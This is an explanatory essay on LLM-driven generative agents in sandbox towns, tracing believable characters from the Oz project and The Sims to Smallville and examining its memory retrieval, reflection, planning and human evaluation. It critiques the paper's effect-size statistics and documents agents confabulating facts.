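# Generative agents in simulated towns: what they show about believable behaviour and what they do not

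## Believable characters before language models

A generative agent is a simulated character whose words and actions come from a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. The model works from a short written description of the character (its persona), a record of what has happened to it, and its current surroundings. Since 2023 researchers have been putting groups of these agents into sandbox towns, which are simulated places with houses, shops, objects and a clock. The characters have no set task and live through their days. The best-known early example is Smallville, a town of twenty-five agents that Park, Morris and colleagues introduced in *Generative Agents* (2023). Later researchers have given their characters hunger and moods, let them pass laws, and in some towns recorded them committing crimes.

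Park and colleagues call their characters' behaviour "believable". In this field, the word is a technical term with a history that goes back to cartoons, and it means something weaker and odder than "true to life", though in ordinary English it sounds like a fairly strong endorsement.

### The illusion of life

Joseph Bates, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, brought the term "believable character" into artificial intelligence from film, theatre and animation. *The Role of Emotion in Believable Agents* (1994) explains that such a character must give an audience the illusion of life, so that they suspend their disbelief, but need not be honest or reliable. Bates's models were the Disney animators of the 1930s, whose drawings had made people laugh and cry.

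Bates led the Oz project, a research group that spent the 1990s trying to build interactive stories with characters a visitor could meet. Loyall (1997), in *Believable Agents*, the doctoral thesis he wrote in the group, recalls that he, Bates and Scott Neal Reilly coined the phrase "believable agents" for their own discussions. He distinguishes believable from realistic. Two of Disney's animators, Frank Thomas and Ollie Johnston, had written that real deer in *Bambi* would have had so little acting potential that nobody would have believed in them, so they drew what people imagine a deer looks like. The Flying Carpet in *Aladdin* has a definite personality even though it has no eyes, limbs or head. A believable character does not need to be clever either. Intelligence would ruin Elmer Fudd, the hunter whom Bugs Bunny always outwits.

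The group first showed its own creatures, four animated figures called the Woggles, at an AI conference in 1992. Three ran by themselves and a visitor steered the fourth with a mouse. The program turned a Woggle's successes and failures, and the decisions of the other Woggles, into degrees of happiness, sadness, fear, gratitude and anger, according to the STUDIO for Creative Inquiry's page *The Oz Project*. Bates (1993), in *Artificial Intelligence and Interactive Art*, described the aim as agents that were "broadly capable, though perhaps shallow". Breadth mattered more than depth because a character has to keep acting sensibly whatever the visitor tries.

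Mateas (1999), a member of the Oz group, argued in *An Oz-Centric Review of Interactive Drama and Believable Agents* that an agent is a success if its audience finds it believable. He thought the usual AI measurements, such as how many problems a program solved or how long a robot ran before it got into trouble, made no sense for characters. He was also wary of systems whose high-level behaviour emerges from simple parts, because they take control away from the artist. An author working in Hap, the group's programming language, kept control over how a character came across by writing its goals and several ways of pursuing each one. Smallville kept the audience as judge but gave up most of the author's control, because a paragraph of description replaced the script.

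### How a Sim decides what to do

Park and colleagues modelled the look of their town on *The Sims*, a game that Will Wright and his studio Maxis released in 2000. Players look after a household of simulated people called Sims. The series, including sequels and expansion packs, has sold 200 million copies, according to OPB's *'The Sims,' gaming's ultimate social sandbox, turns 25* (2025).

Underneath, a Sim is mostly eight numbers. Wardrip-Fruin (2008), in *EP 8.3*, a book chapter that he posted online, lists them: Hunger, Comfort, Hygiene, Bladder, Energy, Fun, Social and Room. Each of these needs falls as time passes, and certain activities push it back up. (A high Hunger score, confusingly, means a well-fed Sim.)

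The Sims stores the instructions for meeting a character's needs in the objects that meet them, so the shower contains the instructions for showering. Forbus and Wright (2001) explain in *Some notes on programming objects in The Sims* that every object has a list of things a Sim can do with it, a check on whether each is currently possible, and an "advertisement" of which needs it would satisfy and how strongly. A toilet advertises up to 70 points of Bladder. Feeding the fish in an aquarium advertises between 1 and 11 points of Fun, depending on how playful the Sim is. The designer can make an advertisement fade with distance. A Sim left to itself compares the advertisements, chooses the action that would do most for its current happiness, and runs the procedure stored in the object. Interactions between Sims work the same way, so when SimSam kisses SimMary, he runs a behaviour offered by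 SimMary's code.

Comparing the offers takes a little arithmetic. Hill and Horswill (2024), in *5000 Characters at Video Frame Rate using Declarative Programming*, ran a simulated state fair on this principle. They took their scoring formula from a published description of the technique by the game developer Robert Zubek, so it may differ from the code inside *The Sims*. Leaving distance aside, it is:

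score = 10/v − 10/(v + d)

Here v is the current level of the need and d is the amount an object offers. Take a Sim whose Hunger is 10 out of 100 and whose Fun is 20, in a room with a meal and a television that each offer 30 points. The meal scores 10/10 − 10/40 = 0.75 and the television scores 10/20 − 10/50 = 0.30, so the Sim eats. If its Hunger were 60, the same meal would score about 0.06 and the Sim would watch television. The score then shrinks with distance, so a nearby television can beat a refrigerator across the house. The calculation takes so little computation that Hill and Horswill ran 5,000 such characters on a laptop at about sixty frames a second.

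Early Sims looked after themselves so well that almost anything a player did made things worse, as Will Wright recalls in PC Gamer's *Will Wright says the original Sims AI was actually too good*. Maxis therefore made the Sims in the released game choose at random among their top few priorities instead of always taking the top one.

Adding the wrong object shows how thin this machinery is. As a programming lesson, Forbus and Wright converted a shower into a "Joy Booth" that advertised strongly for Social, Fun and Mood. The Sims used it so much that they neglected their friends and lost sleep, and with early versions they carried on until they collapsed. A Sim has no view of its life as a whole that could make it stop. Forbus and Wright remark that addictive objects are easy to make, and that the hard part is balancing a whole set of objects so that the resulting patterns look natural.

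Matt Brown of Maxis told a games conference in 2006 that the aim was for characters to seem intelligent rather than to be intelligent, according to *Notes from Matt Brown's (EA/Maxis) invited talk at AIIDE 2006*. If each action made sense next to the ones before and after it, he said, players would supply the long-term story themselves. He said elaborate hidden computation was usually wasted because players mistook its results for randomness.

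### Why nobody could write enough rules

A Sim can do only what a programmer has written into some object. This works in a house but not in an open world, where characters and users can bring about situations that nobody planned. A programmer would have to foresee, for example, a neighbour coming to borrow an egg during a funeral, and there are too many such combinations to write by hand. Park and colleagues consider the usual tools, finite-state machines (a list of states and the events that move a character between them) and behaviour trees (branching sets of conditions and actions), and call it untenable to cover every situation by hand. Reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error against a score, doesn't require hand-written rules for behaviour and had produced superhuman play in StarCraft and Dota 2. But those games have winners, and nobody knows how to score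 a casual conversation between neighbours.

Cognitive architectures, general designs for a whole mind with perception, memory and decision in one system, were the more ambitious attempt. Soar, which Allen Newell's group began at Carnegie Mellon, matters most in this history. It stores know-how as if-then rules. As *Score* (2023), a paper on another rule engine, describes it, every rule whose "if" part matches the situation fires at once on each cycle, and the rules suggest possible actions. Soar then chooses one and applies it. This worked impressively in a bounded world. Soar pilots flew all the US fixed-wing aircraft in a 1997 military exercise that ran for 48 continuous hours, as Jones, Laird and Nielsen report in *Automated Intelligent Pilots for Combat Flight Simulation* (1998). Combat flying, though, has procedures that experts can spell out. People still had to write them all down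 for Soar, and a Soar agent has no general knowledge to fall back on when they run out. John Laird, one of the system's main developers, acknowledged this problem in 2012, according to *Representational Issues in the Debate on the Standard Model of the Mind* (2018). By Park's account in Stanford HAI's *Computational Agents Exhibit Believable Humanlike Behavior* (2023), researchers had abandoned the goal of humanlike simulated characters about ten years earlier because it was too difficult.

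### What a language model supplies, and what it forgets

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to predict what comes next. To predict well, it has to learn a good deal about how people behave in particular situations, such as funerals. Park and colleagues build on the observation that these models already encode a wide range of human behaviour, so a designer no longer has to write it all down.

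A language model takes a piece of text, the prompt, and produces a continuation. A model straight from its first training may continue a question with five more questions, as an exam paper would. Instruction tuning corrects this by training the model further on requests paired with good answers, after which it mostly does what the prompt asks. A designer can then write that Maria is a shy baker who has been up since four and that a customer is complaining about stale bread, and ask what Maria does. The answer will usually be plausible, even though nobody has written a rule for that situation.

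But it is one plausible moment. If you ask the same model about Maria's next morning, its answer won't reflect the complaint, because using a model does not change it. Each request starts from the same trained program, and the only past it has is whatever the prompt contains. (A chat service appears to remember a conversation because its software sends the earlier messages along with each new one.) In 2023, Maria's whole life in a long simulation could not fit in the prompt, since a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. Windows have grown a great deal since, but a character who notices hundreds of small events a day will eventually fill even a large one, and something still has to pick out the one event from last Tuesday that matters when the same customer walks back in. So the builders of these towns wrap the model in a second program that records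 what happens to each character and chooses what to show the model next.

### Four claims about a simulated town

If the characters in such a town look good on the screen, a researcher could make any of four claims about them, and could easily slide from one to another without noticing. An anecdote from Brown's talk helps to keep the claims apart. The *Sims* team had a complicated model of which urinal a Sim would use. With three in a row and a man at the left one, a newcomer should take the right one and leave a gap, unless he has a strange personality. The model did not work reliably, so the team replaced it with a random-number generator. Players were just as happy to make up stories about the choices and to see personality in them.

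Human viewers found the Sims' behaviour *believable*, meaning that they judged it to be what such a character would plausibly do. Its believability therefore depended as much on the viewers as on the Sims.

Behaviour is *coherent* when it fits the character's persona and recorded history. A shy Sim who kept his distance on Monday should also do so on Tuesday, and choosing his behaviour at random each day will not ensure that. Checking for coherence requires reading the character's record, because a single scene may look fine even if it contradicts earlier ones.

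A simulation is *realistic* when it matches the measured behaviour of real people. Checking this would mean counting how often men in actual washrooms leave a gap. A Sim that picks between the two free urinals with equal odds leaves a gap half the time. If real men left one nine times in ten, the simulation would be wrong, however charming it was. Changing the odds to nine in ten would make it realistic on this measure without adding anything to what goes on inside the Sim.

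*Social reasoning* means working out what others know, want and intend, and acting on it. A Sim using it would take the far urinal because he inferred that the other man wanted some room. The game instead chose a urinal at random, but whenever it chose the far one, the player saw the same behaviour a considerate Sim would have shown. The discarded model would not have used social reasoning either, because it contained a rule of etiquette whose writer had already done the thinking about other people's comfort.

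Anybody with access to the code of The Sims can see that its characters do not reason. Wardrip-Fruin thinks such simple characters succeed partly because the game is open about how they work. Their need meters are on the screen, and players are not led to think the game models more than it does. A language model cannot be inspected in this way. When a generative agent leaves a polite gap, the model may have taken the other character's wishes into account, or it may have reproduced a pattern common in its training text, and an observer cannot tell which by watching the scene.

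Park and colleagues claim that the agents in Smallville are believable. In the first footnote of their paper, they explain that describing agents as doing things or going places is shorthand for readability. They write that the agents' behaviours, like those of animated Disney characters, aim at a sense of believability, but that "they do not imply genuine agency".

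## Smallville: how its characters remember, reflect and plan

Smallville looks like an old video game seen from above, with a café, a bar, a park, a college, a few shops and houses, and twenty-five small figures walking between them. A few emojis in a bubble over each figure's head show what it is doing, and clicking on the figure shows this as a sentence, such as "Isabella Rodriguez is writing in her journal". A language model writes the sentence first, and the program then works out where Isabella has to walk and which emojis to show.

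Park and colleagues drew the map themselves and left the walking to ordinary game code that finds a route from one spot to another. Almost everything else goes through one model, gpt-3.5-turbo, which was then the model behind ChatGPT. It writes the characters' plans and conversations, rates their memories, chooses the room for each activity and decides what happens to the coffee machine when somebody makes an espresso. (GPT-4 already existed, but OpenAI was still giving programmers access by invitation only.)

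### Where a character starts

Each character begins as a one-paragraph description. John Lin's describes him as a shopkeeper at the town's pharmacy who loves to help people. He lives with his wife Mei, a college professor, and their son Eddy, who studies music theory. He thinks his neighbour Sam Moore is kind, knows of two other neighbours without having met them, and likes to talk about local politics with his colleague Tom Moreno. The program splits the paragraph at its semicolons and stores each piece as a separate memory. John starts with ten memories, nine of them about his family, neighbours or colleagues. He has no preset timetable or list of possible actions.

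Those ten memories are the first entries in his memory stream, the list of everything he observes, plans or concludes. Each entry is a sentence in plain English, stored with the times when the program created it and last used it.

Many prompts open with a short description of the character, which the program rebuilds at regular intervals instead of reusing the original paragraph. It searches the stream for memories about the agent's core characteristics, its current occupation and its feelings about its recent progress in life. The model summarises the results for each topic, and the program adds the agent's name, age and a few fixed traits (Eddy's are "friendly, outgoing, hospitable"). Since new experiences feed into these summaries, the description changes as the days pass, and the character can develop or drift away from the person its author had in mind.

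The model can't process the picture of the town, so the program describes the map in words. It stores Smallville as a tree, with the whole town at the root, then areas such as the Lin family's house, then rooms, then objects. If the stove is under the kitchen in the tree, the prompt contains the sentence "there is a stove in the kitchen". Each agent has its own partial copy of the tree, which at first covers its home, workplace and the shops it usually visits. The copy grows when the agent enters a new area. When the agent leaves a place, its copy doesn't include later changes there until the agent returns.

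Each object's condition is also described in words, which a user can rewrite. If a user changes Isabella's stove to "burning", she notices in the next moment, turns it off and makes breakfast again. If her shower is leaking, she fetches tools from the living room and tries to fix it. A user can also walk into town as a character, or speak to an agent as its "inner voice", which makes the agent more likely to treat the words as an instruction. When a user told John as his inner voice that he was going to run against Sam for mayor, John decided to stand and told his wife and son.

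### Ten seconds in the Lin family's garden

The simulation advances in steps. Xie, Kang and colleagues (2024) recorded the original program because they wanted to make it faster, and report in *AI Metropolis* that each step covers ten seconds of town time. That makes 8,640 steps a day for each of the twenty-five agents. Park and colleagues' main example of a step is set at 4:56 pm on 13 February, when John is home early from the pharmacy and his son is out for a short walk.

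The step begins with perception, when the program sends John a list of nearby agents and objects, including Eddy. According to Xie and colleagues, "nearby" in the original code means within four squares on the map's grid. The program then adds a sentence to John's memory stream recording that Eddy is walking, and the model scores its importance.

The program then retrieves John's memories with two queries, one about his relationship with Eddy and one about what Eddy is doing. The model condenses the results into a few lines: Eddy is John's son, he has been working on a composition for his class, and he likes to walk around the garden when he is thinking about music.

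The program then puts John's description, the time, what he is doing, what he has just seen and those few lines into one prompt, with the question of whether John should react and, if so, how. Usually the answer is that the agent should carry on, as when a painter notices her own easel. Here the model's answer is that John could ask Eddy about his composition. The program rewrites John's plan from 4:56 onwards and, because the reaction involves another agent, starts a conversation.

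Other actions need a place. For Eddy's walk, the program gave the model a list of the areas Eddy knows, with an instruction to prefer his current area if the walk could happen there, and the model chose the Lin family's house. The program then asked which part of the house, and the model chose the garden. From there the program picked out a particular spot, the "house garden", and moved the figure to it. If an action involves an object, the model also gives the object's new state, so a coffee machine goes from "off" to "brewing coffee". The program writes all the changes into its record of the town, and the next step begins with agents perceiving the result.

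Most of these steps need little or no work from the model, since an agent asleep or at its desk can continue as before. Xie and colleagues found that model calls still took up about 95% of the running time. The original program made every agent finish a step before any agent could begin the next, so twenty-odd characters often waited while two of them talked. On average, only 1.94 calls ran at once. An agent's next step depended on an average of 1.85 agents, including itself, because the others were too far away to affect it.

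### Which memories reach the prompt

After a day or two, an agent's memory stream was too long to fit in a 2023 model's prompt, and a summary of it is a poor substitute. Park and colleagues asked Isabella, who runs the café, what she was passionate about these days. When the model was given a summary of her whole life in town, she talked about collaborations, projects and keeping a café clean and organised. When it was given a selection of relevant memories instead, she talked about making people feel welcome and planning events such as the Valentine's Day party.

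To make the selection, the program gives every memory three scores.

*Recency* is 0.995 raised to the power of the number of town hours since the program last retrieved the memory. The score falls to about 0.89 after a day and to 0.5 after nearly six days. Retrieving a memory returns its score to 1, so memories that are retrieved often keep a high score.

*Importance* is a whole number from 1 to 10 that the model assigns once, when the program creates the memory. The prompt gives brushing one's teeth as an example of a 1 and a break-up or a college acceptance as examples of a 10. The model rated "cleaning up the room" a 2 and "asking your crush out on a date" an 8.

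*Relevance* measures how close the memory is in meaning to the current situation or question. A model converts each text into an embedding, a long list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. One can picture each list as an arrow, and relevance is the cosine of the angle between two arrows, A and B:

relevance = (A · B) / (length of A × length of B)

Here A · B means multiplying the lists number by number and adding the products. For the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), the similarity is 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96, so the two arrows point almost the same way. Arrows at right angles score 0. The program can therefore connect a question about a chemistry test with a memory of a teacher even if the two sentences have no words in common.

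The three scores come on different scales, so the program stretches each to run from 0 to 1 across the memories it is comparing:

scaled value = (value − lowest value) / (highest value − lowest value)

It then adds the three scaled values. The formula allows for different weights, but Park and colleagues set them all to 1. The memories with the highest totals go into the prompt, as many as will fit.

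As an example with invented numbers, suppose somebody asks an agent with only three memories what she is doing on Valentine's Day. Her invitation to the party last came up 24 hours ago, she had breakfast 2 hours ago, and she talked with a friend about research 48 hours ago.

| Memory | Recency, raw → scaled | Importance, raw → scaled | Relevance, raw → scaled | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party invitation | 0.887 → 0.49 | 8 → 1.00 | 0.80 → 1.00 | 2.49 |
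| Talk about research | 0.786 → 0.00 | 6 → 0.67 | 0.50 → 0.50 | 1.17 |
| Breakfast | 0.990 → 1.00 | 2 → 0.00 | 0.20 → 0.00 | 1.00 |

The invitation rightly ranks first by a wide margin. The research talk comes second, only 0.17 ahead of breakfast, which is trivial and unrelated to the question but gets a full point for being the most recent event. Before scaling, the recency scores differed by only about 0.2. Scaling stretches that gap until it counts as much as the difference between a trivial event and a major one. If the program had divided importance by ten and added up the raw scores, the research talk would have scored 0.50 more than breakfast.

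A memory's total also depends on which other memories are in the set. If the agent also had a fourth memory, 24 hours old, in which a friend confides that he is going to propose to his girlfriend at the party, with an importance of 10 and a relevance of 0.95, the invitation would fall to 2.04 and the research talk to 0.90. Breakfast would stay at 1.00 and now rank above the talk, although neither memory has changed. Adding an older memory can raise a score. If the agent had a month-old memory, the 48-hour-old talk would no longer be the oldest, and its scaled recency would rise from 0 to about 0.79. A two-day-old event therefore scores much higher on recency in a town that has run for a month than in one that has run for two days.

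When every memory has the same value on one of the scores, the scaling formula would divide by zero. Mesa-LLM's scaling function, which its programmers wrote to mirror the one in Smallville's published code, instead gives every memory 0.5, so the score does not affect the ranking (*Source code for mesa_llm.memory.episodic_memory*).

Retrieval can go wrong even when the model writes well. An assignment for Stanford's *CS 222*, hosted under the same GitHub account as the Smallville program, has students code the three scores themselves and then interview a synthetic character. For full marks on retrieval, 80% of the memories a student's program selects for each question must match a reference list. The character's answers earn separate marks for how closely they follow the memories. Someone who read only the answers might miss a bad selection, because a language model can produce a plausible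 reply from the wrong memories.

### Drawing conclusions

An agent that has only observations is bad at generalising. Park and colleagues asked Klaus Mueller, a sociology student, which of the people he knew he would choose to spend an hour with. Using only his observations, he chose Wolfgang, who lives near him in the dorm, because Wolfgang appeared in his memories most often, even though the two only ever saw each other in passing.

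The remedy is reflection, in which the model draws general conclusions from an agent's memories and the program stores them as new memories. The program adds up the importance scores of the events the agent has recently perceived and starts a reflection when the total passes 150. It would take about seventy-five events with a score of 2 to trigger a reflection, but only nineteen as important as asking somebody out. In practice the agents reflected two or three times a day.

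To form a reflection, the model first reads the agent's 100 latest memories and proposes the three most salient high-level questions it could answer from them, such as what Klaus is passionate about or what his relationship with Maria Lopez is. The program then searches for memories relevant to each question, whatever their age. The model reads these as a numbered list and writes five insights, each with the numbers of the memories that support it. One insight was that Klaus is dedicated to his research on gentrification, "because of 1, 2, 8, 15". The program stores the insight with links to those four memories.

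Later reflections can build on earlier ones. Notes about Klaus reading and writing in the library lead to the conclusion that he enjoys his research, and several such conclusions lead to a more general statement about how dedicated he is. Together they form a tree, with notes of events at the bottom and increasingly abstract ideas above them.

With reflection switched on, Klaus chose Maria instead of Wolfgang. The model had generated reflections that he cared about research and that Maria worked hard on hers, though in a different field, so the two had something in common. This choice fits his history better than the first, and it could not have come from counting how often he met each person.

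Klaus's answer about whom he would like to spend time with is still a single example, which Park and colleagues chose to explain the mechanism. In a longer interview, printed in an appendix, he is asked again and names Ayesha Khan because they had talked about their research. But Ayesha was also among the agents he had dealt with most often, so he could have given the same answer by counting interactions, without reflecting. The paper's controlled comparison, in which viewers ranked answers from agents with and without reflection, is better evidence.

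A reader who doubts one of a character's insights can follow its links to supporting memories back to the original events. But the model both draws the insight and picks the evidence, and no later step checks one against the other. A mistaken insight enters the memory stream just as a correct one does, and the program may retrieve it the next time a related question comes up.

### From a day to five minutes

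If a program gives a language model only Klaus's background and the time, and asks what he should do, the model will have him eat lunch at noon, again at 12:30 and again at one o'clock. Each answer is sensible for the time of day, but the later prompts don't include the fact that he has already eaten.

To plan an agent's day, the program gives the model a prompt each morning with the agent's description, a summary of the previous day and the beginning of a numbered list, which the model completes. Eddy's plan for 13 February is to finish his morning routine at eight, take classes from ten, compose from one to five, have dinner at 5:30 and go to bed by eleven. A day's plan usually has five to eight entries.

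The model then breaks the entries down into hours. Eddy's four hours of composing start with brainstorming at one o'clock, and at four he takes a break to recover his creative energy. Next, the model splits the hours into pieces of five to fifteen minutes, so that he has a snack at 4:00, takes a short walk around his workspace at 4:05 and tidies up at 4:50. Without this detail, a character who planned to paint for four hours would do nothing else in that time, whereas a real painter also fetches materials, mixes colours and takes breaks. Because plans often change, the program fills in these details only for the near future.

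Each entry in a plan has a place, a starting time and a duration. In one entry, Klaus reads and takes notes for his paper at the desk in his dorm room for 180 minutes, starting at nine in the morning. The program stores plans in the memory stream with observations and reflections and retrieves all three in the same way, so an agent's earlier plans can influence what it does next. When an agent reacts to something, as John did in the garden, the program writes a new plan from that moment on.

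With a plan, Klaus eats lunch once instead of three times. He reads over lunch at Hobbs Cafe at noon, works on his paper in the library at one, and walks in the park at three. At any single moment, this is no more believable than the three-lunch version, and a viewer who watched for only a minute at 12:30 might prefer to see him eating. The plan makes his behaviour more coherent, but this only shows over an afternoon.

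### One line at a time

Characters also draw on their memories in conversation. When John decides to ask Eddy about his composition, the program builds a prompt from John's description, the time, what he has just seen, a summary of his memories of Eddy, and his intention to ask. The model then writes one line for John, asking how the project is coming along.

To Eddy, this line is an event like any other, and he could ignore it. The program searches his memories for his relationship with John and for anything related to what John has just said, then summarises what it finds, which is that his father is caring and interested in his school work. A new prompt combines this summary with Eddy's description and the conversation so far, and Eddy replies that it's going well and that he has been taking walks to clear his head. The program generates each reply in this way until one of them decides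 to end the conversation.

Park and colleagues describe a separate request to the model for each line of dialogue, containing only what the speaker knows. They mention writing both sides in one joint prompt only as a possible way to save computing. Separate prompts let the two characters know different things. If Eddy had a secret he had never mentioned, it would be in his memory stream but not in the prompt for John's lines. A joint prompt would normally contain what both of them knew, and the model would have to keep track of who knew what. Separate prompts don't prove that a character works out what the other is thinking, because the same model writes both parts, and the summary of what John remembers about Eddy already includes the fact that Eddy walks around the garden when he is thinking about music.

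The architecture uses summaries at nearly every stage. *The Role of Summarization in Generative Agents* (2023) treats its parts as versions of standard summarising tasks, but points out that conversations are an exception. The program feeds the previous lines back in whole, which becomes a burden when a conversation is long. Retrieved memories also take up a lot of room. In *Affordable Generative Agents* (2024), which is about cutting the cost of such simulations, the baseline system retrieved 30 to 45 events for each conversation, or about 2,000 tokens of prompt (a token is a word or part of one). Long prompts add to the cost, and Park and colleagues spent thousands of dollars and several days of computing to simulate two days in Smallville.

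Characters also pass memories to one another through conversation. One morning, Eddy tells his father, John, that he is enjoying his new composition. After Eddy leaves, Mei asks John about him, and John tells her about the composition. Nobody scripted the exchange, and John could answer only because the program had stored what Eddy said and retrieved it.

False information can spread the same way. Chu, Chen and Nakayama (2024), in *Cohesive Conversations*, studied the published log of one day in Smallville, which contains 290 conversations of more than one line, an average of about twenty-three per character. Individually, the conversations were fluent and often looked flawless, but comparing them revealed problems. Jennifer Moore told John that she wasn't interested in politics, and John later told a neighbour, Giorgio, that Jennifer was running for mayor. Eddy picked up phrases from the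 people he talked to and lost track of what he was supposed to be composing. By the end of the day, everybody in town was "collaborating" with everybody else. The more conversations a character had, the more alike those conversations tended to be.

Chu and colleagues had GPT-4 score every conversation from 1 to 10 against related earlier ones, and counted anything below 8 as an error. By that measure, 37% of the conversations had problems with consistency and 24.5% had problems with facts. They chose the cut-off themselves, so the exact percentages don't mean much. If anything, GPT-4's scores were too high. For the last tenth of the day's conversations, its consistency scores averaged 7.4, while those of two human readers with the same instructions averaged 5.0, although the readers agreed with each other only moderately.

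They also tried to correct these errors before a character spoke. Their program compared the draft line with earlier conversations, asked a model to diagnose any problem, and had the line rewritten if necessary. This reduced consistency errors from 37% to 32% and factual errors from 24.5% to 19%. Generating three versions of each line and letting a model choose the best one reduced neither kind of error.

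These results suggest that a good memory isn't enough to make a character coherent. Smallville's architecture gives the model access to a character's past, but the model still has to use it properly, and the recorded past may contain things the model made up. Once John has said that Jennifer is running for mayor, his claim can enter his own memory and Giorgio's. If Giorgio repeats it the next day, he will be wrong about Jennifer even though he is consistent with his own memories.

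### Dinner without hunger

Smallville's characters never get hungry. They have no equivalent of the eight numbers that drive a character in The Sims, so no internal value falls when they miss a meal or stay up all night. Eddy eats dinner at 5:30 and goes to bed by eleven because the language model, prompted to complete the day of a nineteen-year-old student, wrote those times into his plan.

This works surprisingly well, since meals and bedtimes must be among the most predictable things in a language model's training text. It also explains the three lunches. A Sim that has just eaten does something else because eating has raised its Hunger score, and it doesn't need to remember the meal. Klaus has no such score, so only a written plan or a retrieved memory in the prompt can show that he has had lunch. Later systems such as *Humanoid Agents* put needs back in as numbers. In Smallville, a character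 who had eaten nothing for a week would carry on as usual unless the prompt mentioned the missed meals.

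## Smallville's tests: ranked interviews and a two-day run

Park and colleagues interviewed individual characters and had people rank the answers, to test whether memory, reflection and planning made the characters more believable. They also let all twenty-five characters live together for two game days and measured how far news travelled, how many characters got to know each other, and how many came to a party.

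### Five answers to every question

At the end of a two-day simulation, Park and colleagues asked each character 25 questions. Five were about the character itself, such as what it does for a living, and five were about its plans, such as what it will be doing at ten the next morning. The rest covered memory ("Who is running for mayor?"), reactions to sudden events such as a burning breakfast, and judgements that call for reflection, such as what to give an acquaintance for her birthday. They also asked Klaus Mueller, the sociology student, who Kane Martinez was. Nobody of that name lives in Smallville, and Klaus correctly answered that he wasn't sure.

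Each question got five answers. One came from the full system, and three came from ablations, versions of the same character that could not use parts of its memory stream. One ablation had no access to reflections, another had no access to reflections or plans, and the third was a bare model with nothing from the stream. Park and colleagues take this last version to represent earlier work on language-model characters. A person wrote the fifth answer. Park and colleagues hired a different online worker for each of the twenty-five characters, and each worker watched a replay of the character's life, read its memory stream and then answered in its voice.

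The judges were 100 people from Prolific, a website where researchers recruit paid participants. Each watched a replay of one randomly chosen character and could look up everything in its memory stream. They then saw one question from each of the five groups, with the answers from all five sources, and ranked the sources from most to least believable. The task took about half an hour.

| Source of the answers | Rating | Sigma | Chance that the full system ranks higher (calculated) |
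|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 29.89 | 0.72 | – |
| No reflection | 26.88 | 0.69 | 69% |
| No reflection or planning | 25.64 | 0.68 | 76% |
| Crowdworkers | 22.95 | 0.69 | 88% |
| Bare model, no memory | 21.21 | 0.70 | 93% |

Some of the differences are easy to see in the answers. Abigail Chen denied knowing Rajiv Patel, an acquaintance, without her memories, but described his enthusiasm for poetry and art when she had them. Maria Lopez had talked with Wolfgang Schulz many times, but without reflection she did not know what he might like for his birthday. With reflection, she suggested books or software for composing music mathematically, since that interested him.

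### What "eight standard deviations" means

The ratings come from TrueSkill, a method that Xbox Live has used to rank video-game players. It extends the Elo ratings used in chess to games with more than two players. Each viewer's ranking counts as one game, with the five sources as players. A source's rating rises when it finishes above others, and rises more if those others have high ratings. Two sources with the same rating should each rank above the other about half the time.

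TrueSkill also gives each rating a sigma, which measures the uncertainty in that rating. With the default settings, a new player starts with a rating of 25 and a sigma of about 8.3, and the sigma shrinks as results come in. Park and colleagues used these sigmas as the standard deviations in Cohen's *d*, a common measure of effect size. They reported that the full system beat the bare model by *d* = 8.16, "or eight standard deviations".

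This sounds enormous, but it divides the gap by the wrong thing. Cohen's *d* is meant to compare a difference with the spread among individual cases. Suppose a survey finds that the men in a country are on average 13 cm taller than the women, and the survey is so large that it pins down each average to within a millimetre. Dividing 13 cm by 1 mm gives 130, but this says nothing about how much taller a typical man is than a typical woman. Heights within each sex vary by about 7 cm, so the effect is a little under two standard deviations. The sigma in TrueSkill corresponds to the millimetre. If Park and colleagues had stopped after ten viewers with exactly the same tastes, the sigmas would have been larger and the "effect" smaller. (The number is also hard to reproduce. The usual formula for *d*, applied to the published ratings and sigmas, gives about 12.)

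A win rate is easier to interpret. TrueSkill assumes that a player's performance varies from game to game around its true skill, by an amount called β, and estimates the chance that A beats B as:

P(A beats B) = Φ( (μA − μB) / √(2β² + σA² + σB²) )

Here μ is a rating, σ is its standard deviation, and Φ converts the result to a probability using the normal curve. Park and colleagues don't report their settings, so the percentages in the table are calculated with the default β of 25/6, or about 4.17. For the full system against the bare model, the gap of 8.68 divided by 5.98 is 1.45, which gives 93%. Against the version without reflection, the gap is only 3.01, which gives 69%. Viewers clearly preferred the full system, but by this estimate about three in ten would have preferred the answers of a character that could not reflect.

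The paper's significance test allows a rough check that doesn't depend on TrueSkill's settings. It gave H = 150.29 for 100 rankings of five sources. Dividing this by 499, one less than the total number of ranks, gives 0.30, on a scale where 1 would mean that all 100 viewers put the sources in the same order and a value near 0 that they ranked them at random. The win rates in the table imply about 0.36, so they may slightly overstate the full system's lead. Both values suggest that viewers tended towards the same order but often disagreed.

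### What the viewers were comparing

The crowdworkers did badly. Their rating was only 1.74 points above the bare model's, which was not a significant difference, although the workers had read the memory stream and the bare model knew nothing about the character's life. This doesn't show that Smallville's characters are more believable than people. The workers were not actors or novelists, and Park and colleagues checked only whether each one's answer about a typical weekday was coherent and in character. Even by that standard, they had to replace four of the twenty-five sets of answers. They describe the comparison as a check on basic competence, not a measure of the best a human could do. Since the workers had the facts, they may have done badly because they put in little effort or wrote less polished answers than a language model does.

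The ablated versions also had an advantage, because instead of living in the town themselves they all drew on the two days that the full system had lived through, minus whatever the researchers had hidden. Park and colleagues did this because separate simulations would have drifted apart and become hard to compare. They argue that it makes their results conservative, since a character that could not reflect would have had poorer experiences to remember. This is plausible, because a character without access to its reflections could still use plans that reflections had helped to shape. But the full system's two days also contained mistakes and borrowed opinions, as the town's log shows, and a simpler character might have picked up fewer of them. Separate runs would be needed to settle which effect is larger.

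Even the winning answers contained errors. Rajiv had heard about Sam Moore's candidacy but said he hadn't been following the election closely. Tom Moreno wasn't sure whether there was a Valentine's Day party but remembered that he needed to discuss the election with Isabella there, "if one is happening". His program had retrieved one memory about the party and missed another. Isabella correctly said that Sam was running, but added that he would make an announcement the next day, although nobody had told her so. Yuriko Yamamoto said her neighbour Adam Smith had written *The Wealth of Nations*, which is by an eighteenth-century economist of the same name.

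Yuriko's mistake is obvious to anyone who has heard of the economist. Isabella's is a bigger problem for the test. Candidates do make announcements, so her answer is believable, and a viewer would have to search her memories to find out that she had invented this one. The viewers had access to her history, so the rankings probably also reflect, to some extent, whether answers fit an agent's past. But nobody measured how often the viewers checked.

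### Talking about a fire and standing in one

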